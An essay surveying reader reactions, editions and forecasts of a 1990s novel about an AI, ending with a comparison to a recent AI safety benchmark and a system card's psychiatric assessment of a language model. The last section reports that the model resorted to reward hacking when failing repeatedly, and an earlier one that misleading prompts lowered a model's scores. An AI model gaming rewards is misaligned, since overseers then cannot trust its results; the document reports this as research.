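Sauvé went further and called the book "a better Crichton than Crichton". In his view, a typical Crichton novel is half guided tour and half race against out-of-control technology, and Harry follows the same plan with more forethought. He still thought *Arc Light* was the better book.

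### The explanations

Kirkus complained that the thriller "ain't thrilling", and Elizabeth partly blames the long technical explanations. She likes science fiction with a lot of science in it, but she thought Harry went on for pages longer than he needed to, and she noticed that even Laura stops listening.

But several of the readers who found the book boring were bored by the action. Sauvé would have cut the robot battles by half. A LibraryThing reviewer who called the book "extremely dull and talky" found the fighting at the end even less interesting than the talk, and spent the last hundred pages thinking about smacking the main characters. Elizabeth found the exciting scenes blurry, and complained that she needed Harry's explanation after the car crash to know that Laura had been in one. Cutting the explanations probably wouldn't have made the book more exciting.

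Some readers enjoyed the explanations most. One LibraryThing reviewer, a programmer who built CAVEs (rooms that surround a visitor with virtual-reality images), did not think it was a great book but wholeheartedly recommended it for being true to the technology. Musick felt after about twenty pages that he was reading his own recent thoughts, and asked the Extropians whether Harry was a member of their institute. Forste (1996), in *Re*, replied within two hours but discussed only the feeling of being drawn to a book, without mentioning the novel.

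Sauvé and the LibraryThing reviewer both found most of the book's ideas familiar, but Sauvé was entertained and the other reviewer was bored. A Goodreads reader, by contrast, discovered science fiction through the book as a teenager, while stuck in Phoenix waiting to go before a judge.

### Laura

Laura annoyed even some of the book's admirers. A Goodreads reader who called the novel a favourite book on AI in 2021 complained that Harry introduces a first-rate academic and then writes "a crazy high school girl with a crush". The Dutch reviewer, who gave the book four stars, also thought her behaviour did not fit a scientist.

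The longest complaint about Laura, from a 2016 review, is that she arrives for a million-dollar job in jeans and a T-shirt, is alarmed by a virtual-reality helmet, and tracks mud through Gray's house when she goes looking for another argument with him. Some of the complaint is plain sexism, since the reviewer also brings up menopause and "feminine intuition". The LibraryThing reviewer makes the more serious criticism without the sexism, seeing little evidence that Laura knows much about psychology.

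Laura is more convincing as a professor in the first chapter, where she is the one who knows things. In the lecture-hall scene, she explains the epilepsy operation clearly, and when the patient starts to sing, she predicts that his singing would match the original recording as closely as if he were wearing headphones. On the island, Harry needs someone to ask what everything is, and he gives that job to his supposed expert. He could have avoided much of the trouble by letting her show a formidable knowledge of minds, even if she was ignorant about robots.

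Laura's theory that moods are separate selves might excuse her temper. If she is right, her swings between craving Gray's approval and resenting him are an example of it. No reader reports that Harry makes this connection, and it would not explain why people have to tell her things twice. One Goodreads reader, who had not yet finished the book in 2011, was more forgiving. This reader remembered finding Laura's emotions erratic but had since fallen in love and expected to understand her better.

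### The closing lecture

Hardly anyone defends the ending. Elizabeth enjoyed about 80 per cent of the book but said the lecture almost ruined it for her, and she compared Harry to someone who explains a joke after telling it. The 2016 reader had already seen knowledge compared to a virus and found the idea "interesting, but not shocking".

Gray keeps his secret for hundreds of pages, which is a serious problem because many of the people most likely to pick up a novel about AI already knew about memes. Dawkins had published the idea twenty years earlier. The lecture may work better on newcomers. A Goodreads reader in 2022 valued the book as an introduction to memetics and understood that Harry had written it partly for that purpose.

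Sauvé mentioned *Society of the Mind* again in his review of *Protect and Defend*, whose epilogue he found disappointing and "lightly borrowed" from the end of the earlier book. He added that he has little trust in the "Great Man" theory of politics, especially when it turns into predestination. This suggests that *Society of the Mind* also ends by presenting someone, most likely Gray, as destined to change history, though Sauvé does not say so.

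### Ratings and editions

A January 2026 copy of the novel's Goodreads page shows 339 ratings, averaging about 4.1 out of 5. Of these, 252 are four or five stars and 19 are one or two. The score is typical for Harry, whose books together average 4.06 on the site.

These raters are not a fair sample of the book's buyers. They chose a long novel about computers, mostly finished it, and cared enough to rate it, in many cases years later. Nostalgia raises some ratings. The Dutch reviewer gave three stars for the story and a fourth for the happy memory of reading it twenty years before. Another reader, who had e-mailed Harry as a teenage fan and received a friendly answer the same day, promised to remember the book fondly forever. Rounding also pushes the average up a little. Elizabeth gave four stars but would have given three and a half if the site had allowed it.

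The American paperback came out in May 1997, according to PaperBackSwap. The bibliographic site Author Wars dates the British hardcover, from Hodder & Stoughton, to the same year and the Coronet paperback to 1998.

A new American paperback followed in January 2015. Author Wars lists the publisher as Argo-Navis, while the bookseller Past Forward lists Pinder Lane & Garon-Brooke Associates, the literary agency that also arranged the German e-book. Both list 250 pages, about half the length of the original hardcover. But Past Forward also lists the book as nearly an inch and a half thick and more than two pounds, so the page count is probably a mistake and not a sign of a shortened text.

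Publishers Weekly reported the sale of the German rights in 1996, but Heyne did not publish its first edition until 2003. The publisher dotbooks reissued it as an e-book in November 2021. The Dutch edition, *Shutdown*, is undated, though the reviewer who owns a copy thinks he bought it around 1996. It is unclear whether the buyers of the Japanese, French and Spanish rights ever published their editions.

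One web search and one search of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, found no scholarly discussion of the novel. This is weak evidence of neglect, because literary scholars seldom post their work on arXiv. Musick's message is the nearest thing to a response from people thinking about AI at the time. The reviews and publishers' descriptions mention no sales figures or prizes, so it remains unclear how well the book sold or whether it won any awards.

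### The forecasts

Sauvé called the story's date, around 2000, "ridiculously optimistic". He was right about Gina and the robots, but Harry also made some good predictions, and a few that came true later than he expected.

The clearest case is the driverless car, which terrifies Laura. Elizabeth, reading in 2014, wanted to tell her to calm down. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so Harry was right about the technology but roughly twenty years too early. Elizabeth also noticed that the televisions that made Gray rich sound like ordinary flat screens.

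Harry did worse with Laura's comment on the internet. Sitting at a slow library computer, she remarks that it has not been the revolution people promised. The first chapter is a better forecast. Many of the strangers who answer her dating profile send obscene messages, some with photographs or videos attached. The long-distance surgery was also close to what happened in September 2001, when surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg.

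The CAVE programmer judged the novel's virtual-reality chamber close to equipment that already existed, apart from the devices for simulating touch and the images that completely surround the visitor, which the novel explains by much greater computing power. Home headsets have since made sights and sounds convincing, but the simulation of touch has lagged behind, and a suit like the one on Gray's island is still far from being an ordinary consumer product.

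One Goodreads reader in 2024 liked the humanlike robots best, but in robotics reality is further behind the novel. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) described the large-scale use of robots with learned high-level behaviour as still "on the horizon". Companies have begun to try humanoid robots in factories, but nothing matches the novel's island, where robots do nearly all the work and raise the next generation.

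The same study tested whether the AI models that might control such robots would choose as badly as robots in fiction do. Sermanet and colleagues asked a language model to recall key decisions by machines in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to invent alternatives to each decision. People then voted on which choices were acceptable. The machines in the stories had chosen acceptably only 21.2 per cent of the time. A current model did so 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when the researchers gave it a list of rules, also derived from science fiction.

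This is encouraging, but it would have shown little about whether the robots on Gray's island were safe. The test measures which answer a model picks when given a dilemma in words. If Harry's robots killed three people by accident, the fault was in how they moved or what they noticed, and a robot could score perfectly on the test and still crush someone. When the researchers added prompts meant to mislead the models, the score without rules also fell to 23.3 per cent, close to that of the fictional machines, though adding the rules raised it to 92.3 per cent.

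Harry's best forecast may be that AI would come from trained neural networks, which is how today's leading models work, though readers seldom mention it. He seems to have been wrong about the hardware, since Kirkus lists "the limits of digital computing" among the book's subjects and today's networks run on digital chips. He was right that such a machine would make mistakes, as both Gina and current language models do.

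### A psychiatrist for a language model

The premise that sounds most far-fetched, that a specialist in human minds would examine a computer, has now come true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of its language model Claude Mythos Preview, includes an independent assessment by a clinical psychiatrist, the kind of specialist Jonathan thinks Gray needs in Harry's first chapter. Jonathan jokes there that Gray's people have no idea how different psychology is from psychiatry, and have picked someone who does not heal anybody.

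According to *Overview*, an online summary of the card, the psychiatrist spent about twenty hours with the model in psychodynamic sessions, a kind of talking therapy that looks for hidden conflicts behind what a patient says. The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality with an excellent grasp of reality. The model's main worries were about being alone and not having a continuous identity. It used psychological defences, which are ways of avoiding uncomfortable thoughts, in only 2 per cent of its answers, compared with 15 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

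Gina would recognise both worries. But the resemblance is weaker evidence of an inner life than it appears, because Anthropic trained the model partly on public text from the internet, which includes many stories about lonely computers. The model may talk like Gina because it learned from those stories how such machines are supposed to talk. Sermanet and colleagues built their whole test from what a model had retained of such stories, without going back to the originals.

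Besides talking with the model, Anthropic looked for signs of emotion in its internal activity, which Laura, a psychologist with a laptop, could not do. *Overview* reports that when the model repeatedly failed at a task, patterns associated with negative emotion became active. In some cases, as the pattern for desperation peaked, the model resorted to what researchers call reward hacking, a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the job. If that link holds up, asking whether a machine is distressed is also a practical way to find out when it might misbehave.

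Laura concludes within a week that her patient is conscious and depressed. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview its most "psychologically settled" model so far, with some remaining concerns. But the company said it was still deeply uncertain whether Claude has any experiences that matter morally.
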